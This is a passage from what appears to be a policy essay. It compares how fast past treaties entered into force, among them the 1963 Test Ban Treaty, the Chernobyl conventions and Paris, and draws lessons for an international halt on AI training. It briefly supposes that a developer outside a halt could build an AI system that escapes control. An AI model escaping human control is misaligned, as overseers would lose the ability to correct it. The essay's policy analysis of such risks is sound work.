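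The Senate's two party leaders asked the president to put his position in writing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points. Four matched the Joint Chiefs' safeguards. The others addressed senators' worries about the use of nuclear weapons in war, Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and the peaceful use of nuclear explosives. None of these promises changed the treaty, so Kennedy did not have to renegotiate it with the Soviet Union.

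Some senators tried to change the treaty's terms. On 23 September the Senate voted 76 to 16 against a proposal by John Tower to delay the treaty until the parties had added on-site inspections, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. Tower's proposal would have reopened the dispute that had blocked agreement since 1958.

The Senate approved the treaty the next day by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. It had agreed in advance to vote at 10.30 that morning, so opponents could not drag out the debate. In the Congressional Record (1963), Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, who voted against the treaty, called the result "a foregone conclusion from the very start".

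Smith also argued that the vote would neither stop open-air testing nor restart it, because Kennedy had already suspended it for as long as the Soviet Union held back. If she was right, the two governments were observing the treaty's main restriction before it bound them, much as Britain and other allies gave Finland and Sweden assurances before NATO could. But the arrangement was fragile. The Joint Chiefs' July memorandum refers to evidence of Soviet atmospheric tests in June, and the voluntary moratorium of 1958 had ended suddenly.

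### Only three countries had to ratify

*The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963) reports that more than 90 governments had signed the treaty by 12 September. Only the three original parties had to ratify it for it to enter into force, and they deposited their instruments of ratification on 10 October, 16 days after the Senate vote. For every other state, the treaty took effect when that state joined.

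France and China refused to sign. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and later held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. China exploded its first device in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. If the treaty had required every nuclear-armed state to ratify, France alone would have kept it from entering into force.

The three powers could tolerate these absences, probably because both countries were far behind them. The treaty also cut fallout substantially even though the two countries kept testing. Absences might be more dangerous under an AI halt, since one developer outside it could still build a system that escaped control.

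### Did the missile crisis produce the treaty?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before Khrushchev withdrew them. Many accounts say this crisis led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) brought the claim into writing on AI, saying that the crisis convinced world leaders to do more to prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

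The historian Jon Buchleiter argues in *Crises as Catalysts* that coming so close to nuclear war jolted both leaders into restarting the test ban talks. The documents partly support him. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy dropping his absolute opposition to inspections. Kennedy replied nine days later that perhaps only those who controlled such weapons fully understood the devastation they would cause, and that he hoped Khrushchev's suggestions would lead to an agreement (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963). In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. Goodby, who gives several other reasons for the treaty, writes that people generally consider the crisis the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a ban.

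Buchleiter also stresses that the crisis would have achieved less without ACDA's earlier work. The agency had kept studying how to verify a ban while the Geneva talks were deadlocked, so a usable proposal was ready when the politics changed.

The timing does not fit the simplest version of the claim that the Cuban missile crisis led to the treaty. The crisis first led to another attempt at a comprehensive ban, which failed over inspections, as earlier attempts had. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev refused to consider a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the crisis. He then accepted roughly what the West had proposed in August 1962, before the United States found the missiles. On this reading, the decisive step was to stop seeking a ban that required inspections.

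The West had offered bans without inspections in 1961 and 1962, and Moscow had turned them down, so the lack of inspections alone can't explain why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963. The missile crisis is one plausible reason, but there are others. His quarrel with China had become an open split, and Chinese and Soviet officials were holding hostile talks in Moscow when Harriman arrived. Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate Beijing. Khrushchev also needed to spend less on weapons and more on living standards. He praised Kennedy's June speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt. Macmillan had pressed Kennedy for a ban throughout.

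Earlier crises had set the talks back. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators were close to a partial ban with a moratorium on small underground tests, but the chance disappeared after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. The Berlin crisis of 1961 helped to end the existing moratorium on nuclear testing. Of the three confrontations, only the one over Cuba was followed by an agreement, so a crisis between rivals does not reliably lead them to agree.

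The missile crisis probably made Khrushchev and Kennedy more willing to agree, and leaving out underground tests gave them terms they could agree on quickly. Without the crisis, the limited draft might have stalled in Geneva for several more years. But if both governments had kept insisting on a comprehensive ban, the crisis would probably have led only to more bargaining over inspections.

### Testing moves underground

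The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for almost three more decades. Kimball and Boese describe this as a concession Kennedy made to win the Joint Chiefs' support. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, total testing increased after the treaty, and by about 1968 the United States was setting off underground explosions in the megaton range. Engineers learned to do underground almost everything scientists had once thought possible only in the open air. They used these tests to develop missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, and missile defences.

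McNamara had argued to senators that the treaty would prolong the American lead, because underground testing was harder and more expensive and the United States had more experience of it. Sceptics on each side thought the other side had won. Smith believed the treaty would protect a Soviet advantage in large bombs.

The treaty largely achieved its public health aim. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, and the treaty ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done most of it. It did much less to slow weapons development. A quick AI halt could have a similar weakness if it covered only training that rivals can detect from outside, because developers could switch to training that rivals can't detect.

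The treaty's success also weakened the campaign for a full ban. Parents had worried that their children's milk contained strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, and many lost interest once the open-air explosions stopped. The three governments had described the limited treaty as a first step towards ending all tests, but negotiators did not complete the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996.

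## Treaties completed after a disaster: Chernobyl in 1986 and 11 September 2001

Two later treaties have a clearer link to a particular disaster than the test ban treaty has to the Cuban missile crisis. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, governments wrote a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which entered into force 184 days after the explosion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived interest in a convention against the financing of terrorism that only four states had joined in 20 months. It entered into force 211 days after the attacks.

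### From explosion to treaty in six months

Chernobyl spread radioactive material over much of Europe, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. Some European countries had bilateral agreements to report accidents, but no worldwide treaty required it. Stephen Burns, a US nuclear regulator, reviewed the legal effects of three major reactor accidents in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). He concluded that Chernobyl had clearly changed international law the most.

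The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy, hosted the negotiations. The IAEA's published record of them includes a decision its Board of Governors took on 21 May, 25 days after the explosion. Government experts then worked on the text of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The agency's General Conference adopted the convention on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, and states could sign it the same day. It entered into force on 27 October, so 83% of the time between the explosion and entry into force had passed before any state could sign.

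The conference adopted a second convention, on helping other countries after a nuclear accident. It entered into force on 26 February 1987, 306 days after the explosion.

### Guidelines written after an earlier accident

Governments had considered a treaty on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s but judged it unattainable. Interest revived in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. According to the NEA and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that the IAEA prepare a convention. Governments saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take time to negotiate, so they began with advisory guidelines that negotiators might use later.

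The IAEA issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and sharing information in 1985. The two conventions replaced them a year later. The accident at Three Mile Island led officials to write down what countries should do, but governments accepted binding duties only after Chernobyl. The guidelines were useful in 1986 in much the same way as the US arms control agency's draft had been in 1963.

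### A duty to tell other countries

The *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) requires a country to notify the IAEA and any state that an accident may physically affect "forthwith". The country must say what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. The duty applies only if a release could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety.

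None of this changes how a country designs or runs its reactors. The lawyer Berthold Moser noted in a 1989 article, which the NEA and IAEA reprinted, that 17 or 18 Chernobyl-type reactors were still operating in the Soviet Union. The notification convention did not restrict them.

The negotiators also made the most sensitive part, reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons, optional. According to Moser, they did so because nuclear-armed states would not accept international rules for their military sector. The five nuclear powers instead gave voluntary assurances that they would report such accidents. India complained about the omission but signed because of those assurances. States could also opt out of binding dispute settlement, and the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did.

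### Three signatures were enough

The convention would enter into force 30 days after only three states had consented to be bound. A state could consent by signature alone, without later ratification. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on 26 September, the day the convention opened for signature, so it had the three states it needed that day.

The convention would probably have taken longer to enter into force if states had not been able to join by signature alone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows that Finland ratified on 11 December 1986 and the Soviet Union on 23 December. Ukraine and Byelorussia, Soviet republics that could join treaties separately, followed on 26 January 1987. If entry into force had depended on these ratifications, it would have come four months later than it did, although the three early signatories might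 have ratified quickly if they had needed to.

Neither Denmark nor Norway had a nuclear power plant. Most of the major nuclear states took years to ratify, as the table shows. Its last column comes from declarations published in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

| State | Ratified | Days from signature | Declared provisional application at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
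| Soviet Union | 23 December 1986 | 88 | Yes |
| China | 10 September 1987 | 349 | Yes |
| United States | 19 September 1988 | 724 | No |
| France | 6 March 1989 | 892 | No |
| West Germany | 14 September 1989 | 1,084 | Yes |
| Canada | 18 January 1990 | 1,210 | No |
| United Kingdom | 9 February 1990 | 1,232 | Yes |
| Belgium | 4 January 1999 | 4,483 | No |

Twelve states declared that they would apply the convention provisionally, before it was in force for them. They were the four in the table plus Ukraine, Byelorussia, East Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Poland, Bulgaria and North Korea. The Soviet Union, whose silence had prompted the treaty, promised to apply it from when it signed. Britain did the same "to the extent permitted by its existing laws, regulations and administrative arrangements".

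Provisional application therefore covered some important countries that the early entry into force did not. It was practical because a government can usually notify other countries of an accident without passing a new law. It may also have made ratification seem less urgent. The Netherlands took five years to ratify, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists no ratification by North Korea. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

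The assistance convention had the same threshold and opened on the same day, but it took four months longer to enter into force. Norway, the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia brought it into force, and the United Nations Treaty Series lists only Norway as having consented by signature alone. Denmark and Czechoslovakia may have wanted more time to consider the awkward questions assistance raises about who pays, who is liable for damage and whether foreign personnel have immunity from local courts.

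### Ten years for a treaty on reactor safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries build and run nuclear plants, might have done more to prevent another Chernobyl. It entered into force on 24 October 1996, 3,834 days after the explosion.

Suggestions for such a treaty went back to the 1960s, but governments had preferred to leave the IAEA's safety standards as recommendations. Binding international rules had long covered ships and aircraft, which move between countries, whereas a power plant stays in one country. Chernobyl showed that an accident at a plant could harm many other countries. But an international conference did not back work on a framework convention until September 1991, and negotiators did not adopt the text until 17 June 1994.

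The convention requires each party to regulate its civil nuclear power plants and to take measures on their siting, design, construction and operation. Its preamble, as printed in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), refers to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. Its drafters called it an "incentive convention". Governments submit reports every three years and review one another's instead of facing penalties. Norbert Pelzer, a specialist in nuclear law, wrote in the NEA and IAEA volume that states would accept only this mixture of binding and softer rules for nuclear safety.

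A shortage of existing text does not explain why the safety convention took ten years to enter into force. By the time of Chernobyl, the IAEA had prepared five codes of practice and 55 safety guides for nuclear power plants, far more material than the two guidelines behind the 1986 conventions. The safety convention's higher threshold for entry into force, 22 ratifications including 17 from states with reactors, can explain only a small part of the delay, because 2,974 of the 3,834 days had passed before negotiators adopted the text.

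The safety treaty probably took longer mainly because it affected how governments ran an important industry at home. The comparison is imperfect because much else changed between 1986 and 1994, including the break-up of the Soviet Union. Still, governments moved about twenty times faster on notification than on safety, even though they had the same accident in mind, used the same agency and had plenty of technical material in both cases.

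Treaties that could cost governments money were slow too. Work on the rules for compensating victims of nuclear accidents lasted from 1988 to 2004. One of the resulting agreements, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, would have required countries with nuclear plants to contribute to a fund for accidents elsewhere. In the ninth year after its adoption, it had three parties and was not in force. Pelzer suggested that legislators would find it hard to justify spending tax money on victims on the other side of the world.

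### The terrorist financing convention before and after the attacks

The UN General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism on 9 December 1999, and it opened for signature on 10 January 2000. Parties must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist attacks, and prosecute or extradite suspects. According to UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force*, the convention also calls for governments to find and freeze such money and for banks to report suspicious transactions.

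The table shows the number of new parties to the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* each month, using dates from the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Period | New parties | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2000 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2000 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2000–February 2001 | 0 | 2 |
| March 2001 | 1 | 3 |
| April–June 2001 | 0 | 3 |
| July 2001 | 1 | 4 |
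| August–September 2001 | 0 | 4 |
| October 2001 | 1 | 5 |
| November 2001 | 10 | 15 |
| December 2001 | 1 | 16 |
| January 2002 | 2 | 18 |
| February 2002 | 3 | 21 |
| March 2002 | 5 | 26 |
| April 2002 | 5 | 31 |
| May 2002 | 3 | 34 |
| June 2002 | 5 | 39 |
| July 2002 | 3 | 42 |
| August 2002 | 1 | 43 |
| September 2002 | 9 | 52 |

The convention gained about one party every five months before the attacks, and more than three a month from then until the end of March 2002. Antigua and Barbuda became the 22nd party on 11 March, which met the number required for entry into force, and the convention took effect 30 days later, on 10 April.

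Eight of the ten states that joined in November did so between the 10th and the 16th, when leaders and ministers were in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate. The UN had postponed that debate from September because of the attacks. Governments could conveniently deposit their instruments while they were there, so the gathering may have concentrated ratifications that would otherwise have been spread over several weeks.

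The treaty took 821 days to go from signature to entry into force, close to the High Seas Treaty's 850. Nearly three-quarters of that time had passed before the attacks.

Many of the early parties were small states, such as Palau, Monaco and Grenada. The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but ratified it only on 26 June 2002, 288 days after the attacks and 77 days after the convention entered into force. Russia ratified in November 2002, Germany in June 2004 and China in April 2006. The convention now has 191 parties, according to the NEA's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*.

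### The Security Council acts in 17 days

The UN Security Council responded to the attacks much faster than governments could ratify a treaty. On 28 September 2001 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every UN member without ratification.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) overlapped heavily with the financing convention. It required all states to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorism, and to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay". It set up a committee to monitor compliance and called on governments to report to it within 90 days. It also urged them to join the terrorism conventions, including the financing convention, as soon as possible. In November, *Resolution 1377* (2001) repeated the general call to join the terrorism conventions.

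These resolutions make it hard to tell how much the shock of the attacks sped up ratification by itself. Every state that joined the convention after the attacks did so after Resolution 1373, which was adopted 17 days later. The first was Azerbaijan, on 26 October. In its description of Resolution 1373, the UN (2001) attributes the rise in membership of terrorism treaties to both the attacks and the resolution.

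The resolution probably made ratification easier as well as more urgent. A government that had to pass a law against terrorist financing anyway gave up little more by joining a treaty that required much the same law. When parliaments were deciding on the convention in early 2002, their countries were already bound by its central duty.

Some of these states would have joined around then anyway. The treaty was less than two years old at the time of the attacks, and most of the 43 states that had signed it were presumably still working through their domestic procedures. But of the 22 states that joined between the attacks and the end of March 2002, 12 had not signed it before 11 September. The attacks, the resolution or both must have mattered a good deal in those 12 states' decisions to join.

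The resolution was a product of the attacks, so it doesn't weaken the case that a disaster can quickly create binding duties, but it suggests that the fastest way to create them may be to bypass ratification. The Council can do this only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not impose an AI halt on either without its consent.

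### Does a ready text work for heavier duties?

In both cases the disaster sped up work that officials had already begun. The financing convention was complete when the attacks happened, and the Chernobyl negotiators had guidelines to draft from. This would explain why the time from trigger to entry into force was so much shorter in both cases than for the ESM treaty, whose drafters had to start from other institutions' statutes.

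The Convention on Nuclear Safety shows the limits of that explanation, because existing codes and guides did not lead to a quick treaty. Governments can agree on technical advice more easily than on which parts of it should bind them. The financing convention is harder to classify. Its obligations were heavier than a duty to notify, because it placed duties on banks and countries had to change their criminal law. But banks could carry on almost all their normal business, and few governments wanted to defend the financing of terrorism.

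Low thresholds also let both treaties enter into force before all the major powers had ratified. If each treaty had required ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, and those states had ratified when they actually did, the notification convention would have entered into force 1,416 days after Chernobyl instead of 184, and the financing convention 1,711 days after the attacks instead of 211. These figures probably overstate the delay, because governments might have ratified sooner if others had been waiting for them. They are still a better guide to an AI halt than the actual times, because a halt would also depend on particular states.

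A treaty requiring governments to report dangerous AI incidents would resemble the notification convention, and states might well complete one within months of a disaster, especially if they had already agreed on guidelines. An obligation to stop training AI models would restrict companies far more than the nuclear safety convention restricted power plants. A prepared text would still save drafting time, but only if governments had already settled what developers must stop doing and how others would check that they had stopped.

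## Shortened procedures: the Paris Agreement, the UK–EU trade deal and New START

Governments have also hurried to meet deadlines when there was no war or disaster. They did so for the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016, Britain's trade deal with the European Union in 2020, and the 2021 extension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Each agreement took effect quickly because governments avoided a step that normally takes months.

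| Agreement | Date to beat | Main shortcut | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | US election, 8 November 2016 | The US president joined without a Senate vote | 196 days from opening for signature to entry into force |
| UK–EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement | End of the Brexit transition, 31 December 2020 | Both sides applied the treaty provisionally | 2 days from signature to provisional application, 122 to entry into force |
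| New START extension | Expiry of the treaty, 5 February 2021 | The 2010 treaty already allowed an extension | 8 days from agreement to entry into force |

### Paris and the US election

Negotiators adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it opened for signature on 22 April 2016. It would enter into force 30 days after at least 55 parties producing at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined. The original plan was for it to take effect by 2020, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Paris Agreement enters into force in record time* (2016). It took effect on 4 November 2016. The High Seas Treaty, which needed a similar number of ratifications, took more than four times as long to go from opening for signature to entry into force.

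Two events that November gave governments a reason to hurry. The annual UN climate conference would open in Marrakesh on the 7th, and the parties could hold their first formal meeting there only if the agreement was in force. The United States would elect a president on the 8th, and Donald Trump had promised to cancel American participation.

No country produced 45% of emissions, so none could block the agreement alone, but it could not take effect without several of the largest emitters. By 4 October, 62 countries had joined, seven more than necessary, but they produced only about 52% of emissions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Paris climate agreement to take effect Nov 4* (2016). The EU joined the next day, which raised the share above the required 55%.

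Climate policy is partly an EU matter and partly a national one, so the EU and each of its 28 members had to join separately. They normally deposit their instruments together once every member has finished its own procedure. This time, ministers decided on 30 September that the EU would go ahead with whichever members were ready. The European Parliament consented on 4 October, and the EU deposited its instrument the next day with seven of its members, including Germany and France. Canada, Bolivia and Nepal joined the same day. By then 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions had joined, according to the World Resources Institute's *Paris Agreement Clears Final Hurdle to Begin New Era*.

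Only the emissions of member states that had finished ratifying counted towards the threshold, so those of the other 21 were excluded. But the EU no longer had to wait for the slowest member, whereas it did have to wait with the amendment that confirmed the ESM's legality.

### Joining without the Senate

President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016 by executive agreement, without a Senate vote. The Republican-controlled Senate would almost certainly have denied him the two-thirds majority needed for a treaty. China joined on the same day. The agreement needed countries producing 55% of global emissions to join before it could take effect. The United States accounted for about 18%, and without it the total on 5 October would have been about 41%. Other countries kept joining through the autumn, so the delay might have been short, but the agreement would not have taken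 effect before the US presidential election.

Obama could act alone largely because of how negotiators had worded the emissions pledges. Countries must "pursue" domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the targets they set themselves. *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement* (Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid, 2024) follows an earlier legal analysis in concluding that this wording does not oblige any individual country to meet its target. The administration could therefore argue that the United States needed no new legislation. It could also point to the Senate's approval of the 1992 climate convention, under which countries had negotiated the Paris Agreement.

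Fredriksson and colleagues also studied when 175 countries ratified the Paris Agreement between 2016 and 2021. Among countries that had not yet ratified, those with a common law tradition, such as Britain's former colonies, were 71% more likely to do so in any given period than comparable civil law countries. They argue that the likeliest explanation is that common law countries are more comfortable with flexible promises, while civil law countries prefer firm and precise rules. They cite another study that found civil law countries ratified more arms control treaties. The result compares countries, so it does not prove that softer pledges made ratification faster overall. It suggests that the early ratifiers of a binding AI halt might not be the countries that were quick to join Paris.

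A binding halt would also be harder to accept by executive agreement. A president could probably order federal agencies to stop training AI systems, but would need legal authority to stop private companies, and Congress might not have granted it.

### What executive consent costs

Congress had not voted on the Paris Agreement, so its supporters there had no recorded majority to defend when the presidency changed. President Trump took the United States out on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought it back 107 days later, on 19 February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The country has joined twice and left twice in less than ten years, each time on a president's decision.

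The rush in 2016 did give the agreement some protection. A party to the Paris Agreement cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year to leave. Since the agreement took effect four days before the election, Trump could not formally leave until near the end of his first term. The second exit took only a year, because the three years had already passed.

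Senate approval would not have prevented a withdrawal. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, although the Senate had approved both by large majorities. But approval by two-thirds of the Senate shows that a treaty has support in both parties, which probably makes it politically harder to leave. A government deciding whether to stop its AI developers in exchange for an American promise would want to know whether both parties support that promise. It might reasonably trust an executive agreement for the rest of a president's term and much less after that.

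The withdrawal clause can make up for some of this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one to catch up, members could still withdraw in time to stay ahead. Four months is much shorter than the notice period under the Paris Agreement, and it would offer little protection against a change of president.

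### A treaty approved in one day

Britain left the EU in January 2020 but kept most of the rights and duties of membership until 11 pm on 31 December. Talks on what would follow began in March and ended on 24 December, a week before the deadline. Without an agreement in place by then, businesses would have faced new tariffs and border checks overnight.

The usual 21 sitting days of parliamentary scrutiny would have taken too long for the UK–EU trade deal. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a day counts only if both houses sit, so ministers would have had to present a finished treaty by mid-November to ratify it by the end of the year. *Parliament's role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (Fowler, 2020) points out that they could instead have declared the treaty an exceptional case and skipped the wait. Liz Truss later did this for Finland and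 Sweden. If the treaty had not required changes to domestic law, ministers could have signed, applied and ratified it without involving Parliament.

But the treaty required changes to domestic law, so the government had to pass a bill, which it also used to remove the waiting period. Section 36 of the *European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* (2020) exempts the trade agreement and two smaller agreements, on nuclear cooperation and classified information, from the 21-day rule. The rule still covers any later treaty that modifies or supplements them. Parliament had also exempted Britain's withdrawal agreement earlier that year to avoid any additional delay, according to the official notes on the *European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020* (2020).

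*Expediting of the European Union (Future Relationship) Bill through Parliament* (Fox, 2020) lists the recommended minimum gaps between a bill's stages, which add up to about four weeks in the Commons and more than five in the Lords. Both houses completed every stage of the Future Relationship Bill on 30 December 2020. The Lords first had to pass a motion suspending its rule against taking two stages of a bill on one day (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 30th December 2020*, 2020).

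The government had published the bill shortly before 2 pm the previous day. It was 80 pages long and implemented a treaty of 1,246 pages that had been public for four days. MPs had about five hours to consider it. Fox found only one other bill since 2006 that both houses had passed through all its stages on the same day, a two-clause bill on Northern Ireland in 2007.

MPs and peers voted on the bill, not the treaty, as Grogan (2020) noted. They could change how Britain would carry out the agreement but not its terms, and rejecting the bill would have meant leaving the transition without a deal. The bill became law on 31 December. The Scottish Parliament had voted to withhold its consent, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* (2021), but only political convention calls for that consent, so the refusal did not stop the Act.

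### Applying a treaty before it is in force

The European Parliament also had to approve the agreement, and it declined to do so in the few days left before the new year. Britain and the EU therefore applied the agreement provisionally from 1 January 2021. Parliament approved it in late April, after nearly four months of scrutiny, and the agreement entered into force on 1 May.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may provisionally apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty allows it or they agree to do so in some other way. They must then generally carry out those provisions as if the treaty were in force. Provisional application ends for a state that tells the others it does not intend to become a party, unless they have agreed otherwise. The EU follows much the same practice in its own agreements.

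Provisional application is easy to end. Even if a treaty requires its parties to give a year's notice before withdrawing, a government that is only applying it provisionally can stop by sending a letter, under the default rule in Article 25. Britain and the EU also set an end date for the provisional application of their trade deal, 28 February, which they later moved to 30 April to give the European Parliament more time.

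Domestic law sets another limit. The British government cannot change domestic law by agreeing to a treaty, so it needed the December Act even to apply the trade deal provisionally. Existing laws were enough for the Chernobyl notification convention in 1986 because officials could issue the notifications themselves. Provisional application of an AI halt would have little effect in a country whose government had no power to make companies stop training.

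It also puts pressure on a parliament that has yet to vote. Members of the European Parliament had far more time than their British counterparts, but by April companies had been trading under the agreement for months, and a rejection would have ended arrangements those companies relied on. Fowler thought that here Westminster had "at least come off better", because it acted before the treaty applied. A parliament asked to approve an AI halt already in operation would face similar pressure. Rejecting the halt would restart training in one country, and others would probably follow.

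Even so, provisional application would suit a halt better than it suits most treaties, because the greatest danger may come in the months between signature and ratification. Negotiators could strengthen the weak exit rule by requiring a notice period before a state ends provisional application. Parliaments would still have to grant any missing domestic powers, either beforehand or as quickly as Westminster did, because negotiators could not supply those powers in the treaty text.

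### An extension agreed ten years earlier

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Joe Biden became president. Biden and Vladimir Putin spoke on 26 January and agreed to extend it for five years. Their governments exchanged diplomatic notes the same day. Under the notes, published by the U.S. State Department (2021), the extension would take effect once both sides had confirmed that they had completed their internal procedures.

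Russian law required parliament to vote on the extension, which officials had warned could take weeks or months. The Kremlin submitted the bill on the day of the call. The next day the lower house passed it by 399 votes to none, according to The Moscow Times (2021), and the upper house approved it within hours. Putin signed the law on 29 January. The two governments exchanged their final notes on 3 February, two days before the treaty was due to expire (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*).

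Biden did not need a Senate vote to extend New START. The treaty the Senate had approved in December 2010 allowed the two governments to extend it by up to five years. That treaty had taken 303 days from signature to entry into force, so a new one could not have met the February deadline. Like the eurozone's guarantee laws, the extension is a partial precedent for advance ratification, since legislators set the bounds of a decision and left its timing to the executive. It was an easy case, though, because it only prolonged limits that both countries already observed.

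The eight-day figure also excludes the earlier dispute over terms. Russia had long offered an unconditional five-year extension. The Trump administration first wanted China to join the talks, then offered a one-year extension in exchange for a freeze on all warheads, with detailed definitions and a verification plan. Moscow refused. The extension went through quickly in January because Biden dropped these conditions. Marshall Billingslea, who had led the earlier talks, said the decision "really abandons all the leverage one has with the Russians". The Pentagon countered that the United States would lose its inspections and notifications if the treaty lapsed. As with Turkey and the NATO accessions, the side more worried about delay was in a weaker position to ask for anything else.

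The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed no extension beyond five years, so keeping binding limits would have required a new agreement and, ordinarily, another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

A halt on AI training could have a similar time limit, with a vote on renewal at the end. Finke considers this simple and easy to verify, but warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to expand. The expiry date would also give lobbyists an obvious moment to press governments not to renew.

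### The case against rushed votes

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's main inquiry into accelerated lawmaking, *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), looked at more than 30 bills that governments had hurried through Parliament over two decades. The committee accepted that fast-tracking is sometimes necessary and concluded that nobody could list all the acceptable circumstances in advance.

The committee's witnesses worried most about mistakes. The civil liberties group Liberty argued that legislation drafted in haste will inevitably contain errors. The Law Society called rushed legislation "invariably bad", but when the committee asked for examples of fast-tracked laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, its representative could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Baroness Royall, then the government's leader in the Lords, denied that speed necessarily produces bad law and said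 that some expedited acts had been very good.

It is easier to show that speed keeps out people who might have spotted a problem. The Clerk of the House of Commons told the committee that in the most extreme cases the ability of outside organisations to comment is "in practice non-existent". Speed also hampers Parliament's own specialists. The 2020 Act gave ministers wide powers to rewrite domestic law, but the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines such powers, published its report, *European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020*, only after the bill had passed. Losing this scrutiny would matter for an AI halt, because few legislators could judge without expert help whether a definition of prohibited training had a loophole.

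Rushed votes also shift power towards ministers, who control most of the Commons timetable. A witness from the legal reform group JUSTICE could not recall Parliament refusing a request to fast-track a bill in 20 or 30 years. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior official, described the temptation to add unrelated measures "from the back pocket" to an urgent bill. Others feared that emergency powers would remain in law long after the emergency.

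Ministers replied that Parliament decides whether to hurry, and that they need consensus in the Lords, where the government has no majority. Chris Bryant, then deputy leader of the Commons, accepted that a fast-tracked law might not be as good as it could have been, but said the government had to weigh that against the need to act quickly. JUSTICE, one of the strongest critics of fast-tracking, agreed that having no way to make laws quickly in a crisis would be irresponsible.

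### Was the deadline the government's own doing?

These replies are weaker when ministers could have foreseen the rush. David Miers, a law professor, told the 2009 inquiry that governments should not fast-track bills on "something that was predictable or had been flagged". The end date of the Brexit transition had been set in law since January 2020. In Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Future Relationship) Bill Debate* (2020), the committee's chair, Baroness Taylor, accepted that it had become necessary to pass the bill in one day, "but only because of the Government’s own actions".

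The government argued in *Territorial extent and application*, part of the official notes to the Act, that it could not have given Parliament more time because it could not draft the bill until it knew the outcome of the negotiations. That is true of the last week of December, but less convincing for the year as a whole. In January, MPs had considered an amendment that would have required a Commons vote on the future treaty and at least 14 days between laying it and ratifying it. A minister objected that such conditions would make it "very challenging indeed" to finish the talks by the end of 2020, and MPs rejected the amendment by 347 votes to 251. Fowler called the eventual proceedings a farce and held MPs partly responsible.

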